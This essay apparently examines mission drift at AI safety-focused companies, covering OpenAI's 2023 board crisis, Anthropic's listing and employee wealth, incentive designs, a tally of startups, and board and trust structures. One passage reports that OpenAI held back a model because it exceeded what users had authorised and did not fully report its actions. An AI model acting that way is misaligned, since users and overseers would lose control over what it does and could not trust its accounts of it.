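The employees had money at stake that week. Thrive and perhaps other investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the offer was due to close in early December. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive was going ahead with the deal, but only on the assumption that it could get him back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Some outside investors were considering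 marking their OpenAI shares down to zero. Shontell also wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture firms, which she didn't name, had helped draft the staff letter.

Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation by an outside law firm. The firm concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. The share sale had gone through in February.

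The staff's attitude to Microsoft's offer is the best evidence that money mattered. They could have kept working for Altman by following him to Microsoft, but current and former employees said they didn't want to, and mentioned both its slower, more bureaucratic culture and the money they would lose. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports this from an earlier Business Insider article. For some of them, the threat to leave was a way to get Altman back while keeping their shares and the company intact.

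Loyalty could still explain many of the signatures. Altman had led the company through the success of ChatGPT, and people may have wanted to protect their colleagues and their work as much as their shares. A venture capitalist told Fortune (2023) that Altman had no real equity in OpenAI. If so, the staff were not simply defending a chief executive who shared their financial interest. Social pressure probably played a part too, because refusing to sign takes more courage than signing once 500 colleagues have done so.

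The board's silence strengthened all of these motives. According to Shontell, the letter complained that the directors had not clearly said why they fired Altman. Employees who knew of no serious misconduct had good reason to trust the leader they knew over four directors who wouldn't explain themselves. Toner said in December 2023 that the board had aimed to strengthen OpenAI and its ability to carry out its mission. In May 2024, six months after the letter and too late to persuade those who had signed it, she accused Altman of withholding information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and of giving it inaccurate information about safety processes.

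These explanations are hard to separate because almost everyone signed the letter. With 97% of employees signing, the size of their shareholdings can't explain much about who signed and who didn't. A comparison of how quickly employees signed with how much equity they held would be more useful, but nobody has published one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its own reading of events as speculative.

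The crisis provides much stronger evidence about power than about motives. The board had full legal authority, but it could not keep its decision once the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. That would be true even if every employee had made the threat out of loyalty. But the dispute was about whether the board could trust Altman, and nobody had asked the staff to accept a delay for the sake of safety. The crisis therefore doesn't show how they would have responded to a clear, well-documented warning about a dangerous model.

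### Employee wealth after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's staff now have far more at stake than OpenAI's did in 2023. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to the Hindustan Times. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity. That is an average of about $44 million each.

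The average is misleading because early employees own so much. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million. If Hill is right, the median employee has only a little over $10 million. A 10% fall in the share price would cost that person about $1 million, more than the highest annual base pay Anthropic was offering senior engineers.

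Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each* notes that Reuters could not verify these outside estimates. Another research firm, Sacra, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity, whereas Hill thinks 5,100 current staff have at least $1 million in total equity. The company's own filing is firmer evidence. It shows that at the end of September, employees' options were worth $119 billion more than they would cost to exercise, and that $73 billion of that was in options staff could already exercise.

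The listing gives Anthropic scattered public shareholders, as in Hart and Zingales's model, but does not expose it to the model's hostile bidder. Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share, so nobody can take over the company against their will. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react when a safety decision hurts profits, giving investors reason to pressure the company.

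Employees will also see within minutes how much each decision costs them. At a private company, they might wait a year for the next share sale to learn how a delay had affected their wealth. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the new fortunes to raise "egos and sense of stakes" inside Anthropic. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei responded to such worries by promising that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

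Selling shares could make employees more independent. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's annual results. An employee with $10 million in shares who sells the full 45% at an unchanged price has $4.5 million in cash before tax. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost her $550,000 instead of $1 million, and she could afford to resign over a decision she thought dangerous. The same money might let Anthropic's most safety-minded employees leave for charities or start their own companies, which would weaken Anthropic's culture.

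Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some investors might pay less for the stock because Anthropic has a legal duty to consider the public benefit. Such a discount would be mildly good news for the mission, since it would mean investors expected the company to give up profit for it. If there is no discount, investors may think safety is good for business, or they may not expect Anthropic to sacrifice much profit.

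All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledges at $112 billion at the offer price, or $16 billion per founder. That would leave each with about $4 billion. The company has also set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity to charity.

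The pledges reduce how much the founders personally gain from a higher share price, but the founders still have a charitable reason to want one. A 10% fall would cost each founder about $400 million and the founder's charities $1.6 billion. Founders who expect that money to save lives might find it harder to accept a delay than founders who expected to spend it on themselves. The pledges are also voluntary and revocable, according to Sloan, who cites the company's prospectus. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

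### Paying people and raising money differently

A company could try to change what its equity rewards. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers grants in which the number of shares an employee receives after three years depends on whether the company has met its safety goals. Other companies have tied executives' pay to goals such as lower carbon emissions.

Such grants would have to be very large to outweigh ordinary equity. Suppose the employee with $5 million in shares keeps $1 million of it only if the company avoids a serious safety failure, and that skipping the final tests raises the chance of a failure from 1% to 6%. Her expected loss from skipping them is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000, while the delay would cost her $500,000. For the two to balance, $10 million of her equity would have to depend on safety, twice as much as she owns. Rewarding her for completing the tests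 would work better, since the company can check that without waiting for a rare disaster.

But someone has to decide whether the company has met its goals. The chapter cites research finding that companies set environmental and social targets that executives nearly always reach. A board that has begun to drift could set similarly easy safety targets, so the chapter favors having an outside body, such as one like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, make the judgment. Paying people for a clean safety record also gives them a reason to hide accidents.

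The chapter's other objection is that some dangers may take decades to appear, and few people would accept a job that pays them in 20 years. This objection is weaker now that many people who work on AI expect dangerous systems within a few years. However, withholding shares couldn't penalize anyone after human extinction.

Other ways of raising money would make the company less dependent on equity. Legal scholars have proposed corporate social responsibility bonds, which the company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. Another proposal, FLY paper (flexible low-yield paper), is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Both give the company cash to pay staff and suppliers, and both cost its owners money if it drifts.

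In the takeover example, the clean company was worth $100 million and the dirty one $150 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $50 million for drifting to leave the owners worse off than staying clean. If the clean company has issued a $10 million bond of the first kind, its owners keep the full $100 million by staying clean and $140 million by drifting.

Suppose instead that the company took a $10 million loan that converts into 30% of its shares. Owners who don't drift repay the loan and keep $90 million, ignoring interest. Owners who drift keep 70% of $150 million, or $105 million, so they still make more. Drifting leaves them worse off only if the loan converts into more than 40% of the company.

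The convertible loan's one clear strength is that its penalty grows with the company. If both values rose tenfold, a $10 million bond would hardly matter, but losing 40% of the shares would cost the owners $600 million. Its weakness is that the lender makes a large profit when the company drifts. A lender who put in $10 million would end up with shares worth $60 million in the smaller company. The loan is therefore safest with a lender who would rather see the mission succeed than collect that money, and the contract must still define what counts as abandoning the mission.

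Investors like that are scarce. Someone who buys the forgivable bond loses the whole investment if the company keeps its promise, so the purchase is close to a donation. Private startups also can't sell such bonds to the general public, where many people might accept a lower return. They depend on wealthy individuals and institutions, only some of whom put a mission ahead of profit. When OpenAI justified changing its structure, it said that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of building advanced AI. Anthropic can now reach ordinary investors through the stock market, but it has just raised $81.3 billion by selling normal shares, so it has little reason to offer them anything more restrictive.

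A few investors separate the mission from their own wealth. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. The couple also fund AI safety research and many other causes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Such investors might support a costly delay, although even a nonprofit can do more good if its shares rise in value. They also lose influence as later funding rounds dilute their stakes, just as founders do.

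Competition limits all these remedies. An engineer who doubts that AI is dangerous can join a rival that offers ordinary shares with no safety conditions, and an investor with the same doubts can fund that rival. The chapter concludes that people who take the risks seriously should not leave the problem to private companies.

The remedies are more likely to work at a small safety firm, because it needs much less money. Ten employees at $200,000 each cost $2 million a year, which a few committed lenders could provide while the firm looks for customers. It could then offer higher salaries and smaller equity grants. Some candidates would turn the offer down, but those who accepted would lose much less money from a delay.

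## How often safety-focused companies have drifted

Deadlines, customers, new staff and investors can each pull a company away from its purpose, but that doesn't show how often companies drift. People who work on AI safety disagree about how common drift is, partly because some ask whether a company has left its purpose, while others ask whether it has made the world less safe.

### What critics and supporters claim

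On LessWrong, one writer claimed that every for-profit company started by safety-minded people had done more harm than good. The writer later called this too general and limited the claim to developers of frontier general-purpose AI, adding that companies with narrow products and almost no chance of speeding up powerful AI were probably good for the world. The revised claim covers only a handful of companies and gives little reason to discourage someone from selling a tool for testing chatbots.

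In the discussion of BlueDot Impact's essay on safety startups, a critic wrote that safety companies have "a very bad track record of sticking to their guns". Mawby and Landes, defending the essay, replied that people often say this but that there are too few known examples to call it a pattern. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) sets out a stronger version of the complaint, that safety organisations always drift when they commercialise, and uses OpenAI as the example.

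Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people in AI safety, argues in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* that for-profits "massively distort" their founders' incentives, because customers mostly want to improve their own lives. Nonprofits have to please funders, but Woods thinks this distorts incentives only slightly, because funders usually want to improve the world too. Woods still thinks people can start a for-profit safety organisation, but advises them to try a nonprofit first. The argument is a judgement about incentives, and Woods does not count how many companies have drifted.

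Mission drift and harm can each occur without the other. A team that set out to detect deceptive AI but ended up selling transcription software would have abandoned its mission but hardly changed how fast AI develops. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". If its safety methods failed and it built something dangerous, it would still have followed its founding plan.

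Another participant in the LessWrong discussion gave a reason to expect harmful drift in particular. Safety-minded founders differ from other founders mainly in expecting very powerful AI, including AI that speeds up AI research. People seeking profit look for what others have undervalued, so the same expectation that worries these founders also makes powerful AI look like their best business opportunity.

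The argument in the reply to BlueDot's critic was that safety startups are worth the risk because, by some estimates, the world spends about $250 on AI capabilities for every dollar it spends on safety. With, say, $100 million a year going to safety and $25 billion to capabilities, a startup that spends $10 million adds 10% to safety spending if it keeps to its mission and 0.04% to capabilities spending if it drifts. On those figures, even a high rate of drift looks tolerable. But the calculation assumes that a company stays small after it drifts. ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI, so one very successful company that drifts could matter more than many that fail harmlessly.

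### OpenAI since 2015

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory that planned to make its findings public and free of royalties. In its early tax filings, it stated its goal as advancing "digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", without any need to make money. Because the goal was to advance digital intelligence, capabilities work was part of the plan from the start.

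Training larger models took more money than OpenAI's donors had given. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft's total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University. Investors put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024, on the condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI removed the cap on their profits. The for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

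*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes how safety research at the two companies changed. Around 2018, safety researchers there had several proposals for supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, but they mostly built reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they soon applied to language models. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the effort to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued, among other things, that safety research needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with people.

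By 2021, some safety-minded researchers at OpenAI were working on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. The safety argument was that a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT reportedly inherited much of WebGPT's code. These researchers never had to decide to stop working on safety, because each project came with a safety argument.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the human-feedback work, has argued that the technique mattered less than this suggests, and that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on examples of good conversations with much the same effect. The essay's counterevidence is a result from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This shows that the technique was valuable, but it can't show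 how well a chatbot trained only on good conversations would have sold.

The essay also accuses many of these researchers of rationalising what they already wanted to do. Its writer was there and includes himself in the criticism, which makes the account more credible, but outsiders can't verify the researchers' motives. The order in which the papers and products appeared is easier to check, and it fits the claim that safety research at OpenAI led to its main product.

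OpenAI's mission statement has attracted more attention than its research history. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the wording in the company's tax filings. The article lists six wordings, which makes five changes rather than six:

- The filings for 2016 and 2017 said OpenAI wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. The 2018 filing dropped this.
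- The 2020 filing made only small changes to the wording.
- In 2021, OpenAI's aim changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself.
- The filings for 2022 and 2023 said that AI should benefit humanity "safely".
- The filing for 2024 removed that word, along with the promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

The last of these is OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which Sam Altman signed in November 2025. It gives the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, who noticed the change, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of product safety. OpenAI says the words changed but the goal of benefiting humanity did not, and it still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website.

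The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence of drift than the headlines suggest. Gioino writes that the word had appeared in every earlier filing, but among the wordings the article quotes, only those for 2022 and 2023 include it, though the older ones all mention "safe" AI. OpenAI had also published nearly the same sentence as the new one in a 2018 statement of principles, long before the restructuring. Still, as Ebrahim points out, it is harder to hold a board to a purpose that its mission statement doesn't mention.

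OpenAI had included the promise about financial return in every filing since 2016. Its removal is more informative because it matched a real change in what the company owed its investors.

OpenAI's recent release decisions don't show a simple decline in its commitment to safety. In September 2026, the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She also said that a model that never oversteps may give up too easily on difficult tasks. OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and the company was under scrutiny after the summer's break-ins, but it did give up a launch before the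 public had used the model.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI has drifted from its founding promises about money and openness. The evidence that it has drifted on safety is less clear. OpenAI dissolved two teams and lost many safety researchers, but it has also paused training and withheld a model.

### Anthropic since 2021

Anthropic's founders meant to work on large models from the beginning. In its first paper, the company set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that most alignment research (research on making AI do what people intend) was narrow or speculative, and that language models were now good enough for researchers to work on the problem directly. *What just happened?* objects that no such general assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was inventing the assistant it proposed to make safe.

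Anthropic was cautious about releases at first. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and models already on the market had narrowed. Even *What just happened?* praises Anthropic for not releasing first.

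Critics say Anthropic's caution did not last. The company reportedly gave private assurances that it would not push the frontier of capabilities, but its 2024 models arguably did. A reply defending BlueDot Impact's essay, which is friendly to safety startups, calls Anthropic the strongest example of the critics' complaint and says it is "now clearly accelerating the frontier". Critics also point out that Dario Amodei's work at OpenAI helped start the race he now cites as a reason for Anthropic to compete. They object to Anthropic's efforts to automate alignment research because a model that can do such research can probably also do capabilities research.

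Anthropic argues that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to them. It also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders, where it can influence rivals and governments. BlueDot's defender cites Anthropic's arguments for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which would probably have received less attention if a company without a leading model had made them.

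Much of this dispute depends on how much danger Anthropic adds by speeding up the race and how much it removes through research and influence, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic, and that faster competition raises it to 11%. Anthropic's safety methods would then have to cut the risk by about 9% to cancel out the increase. Cutting it by a fifth would bring it down to 8.8%, but cutting it by only a twentieth would leave it at 10.45%, and the world would have been safer without the company. People who disagree about Anthropic often disagree about these numbers, even when they agree about what the company has done.

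Anthropic has changed most clearly in how it handles releases. In 2022 it held back a model partly to avoid speeding up the AI race, and now it competes to have the best one. Its stated reason for being at the frontier has changed much less. The company has drifted if its founders intended to stay slightly behind, but not if they always intended to lead once rivals had closed the gap. Reported private assurances suggest that at least some early supporters expected Anthropic to stay behind.

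### Smaller companies and a rough count

The table includes companies that sell products or take investment and whose founders gave making AI safer as a main reason for starting them. It includes only those with enough public information to compare their origins with their work in 2026. It also includes businesses that grew out of nonprofits that aimed to make AI safer. The table leaves out DeepMind because it set out mainly to build advanced AI, although its co-founder Shane Legg had warned about the technology.

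| Company | Founding purpose | Main work in 2026 | Documented change | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advance AI for everyone's benefit, with no need for profit | Builds and sells frontier models | Nonprofit laboratory became a business with uncapped returns | Cost of training large models |
| Anthropic | Make advanced AI safe by working on large models | Builds and sells frontier models | Moved from holding back a model to competing for the lead | Competition and cost of computing |
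| Conjecture | Alignment research | Offers AI to large businesses | More emphasis on business efficiency | Need for revenue |
| Safe Superintelligence | Build safe superintelligence and nothing else | Research on its own models | None confirmed | – |
| Elicit | Help people reason better with AI (from the nonprofit Ought) | Sells a research assistant for scientific papers | Nonprofit project became a company | The product found users |
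| Goodfire | Understand how AI models work inside | Interpretability research and tools | None found | – |
| Apollo Research | Test models for deception | Tests models and builds tools to monitor coding agents | Nonprofit became a public benefit corporation | Belief that safety tools can pay for themselves |
| Andon Labs | Reduce risks from autonomous AI | Safety benchmarks and evaluations | Dropped its first product | The first idea failed |

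Conjecture is the hardest of the small companies to judge. Its founders announced it in 2022 as an alignment research startup. By August 2025, it was looking for partners for Tactics, a tool for building automations. Built In's 2026 company profile, *Conjecture*, says the firm has 17 employees and offers large businesses AI to "supercharge efficiency and productivity". Although that description would fit an ordinary software company, Conjecture presents Tactics as the foundation of "cognitive emulation", its design for AI with limited abilities and reasoning that people can follow. Selling Tactics could be a way to carry out the mission if the design works. If it doesn't, customers may still buy the tool to save money, and the company will have become a seller of automation.

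SSI has changed less, though investors have given it far more money. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia bought a substantial stake in July 2026, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. The company still had no product. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards one. One investor said SSI's first language model would appear within days, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did.

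SSI has promised that safe superintelligence will be its only product. If it sold an ordinary language model to satisfy investors, it would break that promise, whatever the model's safety features, and outsiders would be able to tell. Buying more computers without selling such a product is consistent with its founding plan.

Elicit grew out of Ought, which studied how to break reasoning into steps that people could check. Elicit's research assistant finds and summarises scientific papers. Users who check each step of a literature review are doing something close to what Ought had in mind, but others may just want a convenient way to get a quick summary. Even if most customers only want summaries, Elicit seems unlikely to do much to speed up dangerous AI.

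Apollo's change of legal form is public, but it doesn't by itself show a change of purpose. The greater risk of drift may come later, through many small product decisions. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, warning that it is "very easy to rationalize all of these decisions".

Of the eight companies in the table, OpenAI has clearly left an important part of its founding purpose, and there is a reasonable case that Anthropic and Conjecture have too. The rate of drift is therefore 13% if only OpenAI counts and 38% if all three do. Both figures are very uncertain because the sample is so small. The 95% confidence interval is less than 1% to 53% for one company in eight, and 9% to 76% for three in eight.

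Conjecture has 17 employees and SSI a little over 50, while Anthropic has 5,300. So the critics and BlueDot's defender could both be right. Most safety startups may keep to their mission, even though most people who work for one are at a company that critics accuse of departing from its mission.

The list also misses companies in ways that could push the rate up or down. A startup that runs out of money in its first year never has a chance to drift. A startup that turns into a payroll software company stops appearing in discussions of AI safety, so a researcher looking for safety startups in 2026 won't find it. New companies also keep changing the total. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new AI research laboratories in two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most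 ten, had released anything commercial. Only some of the 29 were founded for safety, and most are too young to show whether they will keep to their plans.

Nearly everyone who judges these companies has something at stake. Mawby is building a safety startup, former employees may have left after a dispute, and people who want to halt AI development have reason to see any frontier developer as a failure. The companies describe every change as consistent with the mission.

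There is also no comparison group. If 40% of safety startups changed their purpose within five years, compared with 60% of ordinary software startups, the safety startups would be unusually steady, even though 40% sounds alarming on its own. Nonprofits would make another useful comparison. Nobody seems to have followed all three groups from the year they started.

### When people move and the company stays

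The list excludes Mechanize, which often comes up in arguments about drift, because the company never claimed to exist for safety. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the research group Epoch AI to found it in 2025. It builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data, with the aim of automating the whole economy.

Many people in AI safety were still angry. Epoch had raised money and recruited staff through an effective altruism forum, and some donors probably thought they were funding safety research. Critics feared that Mechanize would use what its founders had learned at Epoch to bring powerful AI closer.

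Others replied that Epoch studied AI's progress without taking a side, and that the three founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments for AI risk. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's founder, said he too had become more sceptical as he learned more. He added that Epoch's staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him could still use its work.

The case shows how safety funding can support capabilities work even when no company changes its purpose. A donor pays for research, the researchers gain skills and a reputation, and some of them leave to build something the donor would not have funded. A count of drifting companies does not include this, or movement the other way, such as engineers who leave a large developer to join a firm that tests that developer's models.

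Donors could ask about mission drift before they give money. One commenter on the Mechanize launch considered a group that raises several years' funding and then changes its view of AI risk before spending it. The commenter suggested that the group might owe the unspent money back if its donors would not have funded an organisation with the new view. That would be harder to apply to skills, since employees can't return what they have learned.

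### What researchers found in microfinance

Researchers have measured mission drift more carefully in microfinance, where there are hundreds of lenders and many publish comparable accounts. The size of a lender's loans also gives a rough idea of how poor its customers are.

Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, used reports by specialist rating agencies to study 379 lenders in 74 countries. They measured drift mainly by average loan size, but also looked at whether lenders had moved from group to individual borrowers, from rural to urban customers, or away from women. They found no general drift. Average loans had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not shifted towards individual or urban customers.

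Lenders in the study that earned more per customer tended to make larger loans, but so did lenders with higher costs per customer. A lender could therefore earn more without abandoning poor borrowers if it also cut its costs. All the lenders in the sample had obtained a rating, often to attract funding, so the results may not apply to small lenders that never sought one.

Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch found more mixed results in *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), a study of 124 lenders in 49 countries. They compared profitability with average loan size and the share of loans that went to women. Larger lenders tended to make larger loans and lend less to women. But among lenders that dealt with individual borrowers, those able to cover their own costs did not serve fewer poor people. Weaker outreach seemed to be linked more consistently to size than to profit.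 The study mostly compared lenders with each other, so it can't show that any particular lender changed as it grew.

Average loan size can also suggest drift where there is none. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who borrow $200 each, and adds 100 shopkeepers who borrow $2,000 each. The average loan rises 82%, from $200 to $364, although the lender still serves all its original clients. It may even use its profits from the shopkeepers to keep the poorer clients' loans cheap. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz made this point in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011), and added that loans also grow when successful clients come back to borrow more.

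A falling share of safety staff at a growing AI company is just as hard to interpret. Having both the share and the total for each year would help, but safety-focused AI companies don't publish them in a form that outsiders can compare.

The microfinance results give some reason to doubt that commercial organisations always abandon a social purpose. They are less reassuring about frontier AI, because a few extreme cases may barely affect an industry average. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit, became a bank and sold shares to the public in 2007. Its customers were paying around 100% interest a year, including tax. This seriously damaged the reputation of microfinance, but most borrowers elsewhere were unaffected. If one frontier AI developer drifted and caused a catastrophe, the good conduct of a hundred small safety firms would do little to reduce the harm.

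### How Etsy changed after it listed

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is a useful comparison for a company that goes public. It opened in 2005 and in 2012 became a certified B Corp, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy listed its shares in 2015 at $16 each. After a strong first day, the price fell below $16 and stayed there for much of the next two years.

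In May 2017, an investment firm with a small stake publicly criticised Etsy's costs. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its own members, Josh Silverman. By the end of June, the company had announced that it would cut more than a fifth of its staff. Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation to keep its B Corp certification, and it let the certification lapse instead.

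Etsy's share price more than tripled by the end of 2018, and many sellers gained from the extra customers, although the company also raised its fees. In 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries. The new management arguably served Etsy's purpose better if that purpose was to help small craftspeople earn a living, but people who think it was to run a different kind of company would call the same events drift.

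Etsy had a social purpose and a sincere chief executive, but investors could press for change and the board could remove him. Anthropic's founders have kept a majority of the votes, so an investor with a small stake could not force such changes there.

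## Boards and trusts meant to protect the mission

Etsy's directors could replace its chief executive because company law gives boards that power. Directors who care about a mission can use the same power to protect it, but according to the founder's account of drift, a value-aligned board is one of the first things busy founders skip. Anthropic has done the most to build in this protection, by giving trustees who own no part of the company a say over most of its board seats.

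### What directors can do about drift

A board's strongest power is to hire and fire the chief executive. It also approves the yearly budget and any sale of new shares or of the company itself. A board can therefore insist that a fixed share of computing power goes to safety research, and ask every quarter how it was used. It can turn down an investor who wants a veto over the company's purpose, or a buyer who would close the safety team.

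Most small decisions do not reach the board. The board of the hypothetical company that sold a monitor to a bank would never have voted on whether to drop its deception research. Directors who meet eight times a year for three hours spend 24 hours a year in meetings, about three working days. They will notice slow drift only if they ask for figures that would show it, such as the hours spent on deception research since the last meeting.

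Who appoints the directors matters at least as much as what powers they have. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual arrangement, in which stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have good reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first, even if they admire the mission.

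Directors also depend on the executives they supervise for most of what they know. Helen Toner complained that Sam Altman had withheld information from OpenAI's board. A startup can give directors the right to see full test results and to talk to safety staff without the chief executive present. But directors also need enough expertise to know whether a 1% failure rate in a test is alarming or trivial.

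Finally, the chief executive has to believe that the board would act. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman in November 2023 but could not keep him from returning. The threat of dismissal is more believable if the board has a successor in mind and can explain its reasons to the staff. Milder penalties also help. Refusing to approve a budget, for example, is much less likely than firing the chief executive to make most employees threaten to resign.

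### A board for a company of five

A startup with two founders, three employees and no outside investors can manage with a board made up of the founders and an independent mission director. The director casts the deciding vote when the founders disagree. When the founders agree, they can outvote the director 2–1, but they have to explain their decision to the director first.

The mission director's seat needs protection from future shareholders. One way is for the charter to create a special share whose only right is to elect and remove that director, and for the company to give the share to a nonprofit or an outsider both founders trust. The charter should also require the holder's consent to any change in the seat. Otherwise, a later majority that couldn't remove the director could abolish the seat instead.

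A fixed cash fee is better than equity for this director, because shares would make a safety delay expensive for the one person who is supposed to be indifferent to its cost. A two-year term lets the holder of the special share replace a director who has lost interest without accusing them of anything. The field is small, so the founders will probably know every plausible candidate socially. They could ask each one what would make them resign, and be suspicious of anyone who can't answer.

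If new investors take a board seat in the first priced round, the board has four members and can split 2–2. Adding a fifth director, chosen jointly by the founders and investors, prevents ties but weakens the mission director, who can now lose a vote even with one founder's support. The founders may therefore want to give the mission director a veto over a few matters, such as changing the purpose clause or selling the company. A veto over everything would be dangerous because a director who misjudged the situation could block a funding round a month before the company ran out of money.

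A named outsider can break ties on ordinary business. Disputed releases need a different rule, because the wording of the release rule determines what happens in a tie. A 2–2 vote stops a release if the company needs approval from a majority of directors, but lets it go ahead if the board needs a majority to block it. Founders who write the rule in a hurry could easily choose one of these versions without realizing it.

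The seat and the special share belong in the first charter, because only two people have to agree to them at that point. Finding the right person for the seat takes longer. To keep the founders from putting off the search, the charter could bar the company from closing a priced round while the seat is empty.

These safeguards don't stop two determined founders from changing a product's direction a little every month, but they do give the right to ask about those changes to someone the founders can't dismiss.

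### How Anthropic set up its trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A investment documents in 2021, but the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. At the end of its Series C round, it amended its charter and created the Trust.

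Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal imposes on people who are not part of it. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain with a company over what it gets, and Anthropic thinks AI may affect the public more than almost any earlier technology. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh those effects, but the public has no way to make them do so. The trust is meant to provide that accountability, mainly in extreme situations. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy.

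Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who included Paul Christiano. Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their successors. Anthropic has since said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped contributing, but also one whom the others find difficult.

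By August 2026 the trust had only three members, one of them Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the most recent trustee to leave was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. They also reported that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, receive no shares, and often attend board meetings.

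A trustee who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they own no shares. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. A waiting period of a year or two before trustees could join the company would reduce the problem.

### Who elects the directors

Descriptions of Anthropic's board go out of date quickly. In 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust elected one of five directors and would eventually elect three. The board now has seven seats. The company has also added new classes of shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them from the amended prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a share sale.

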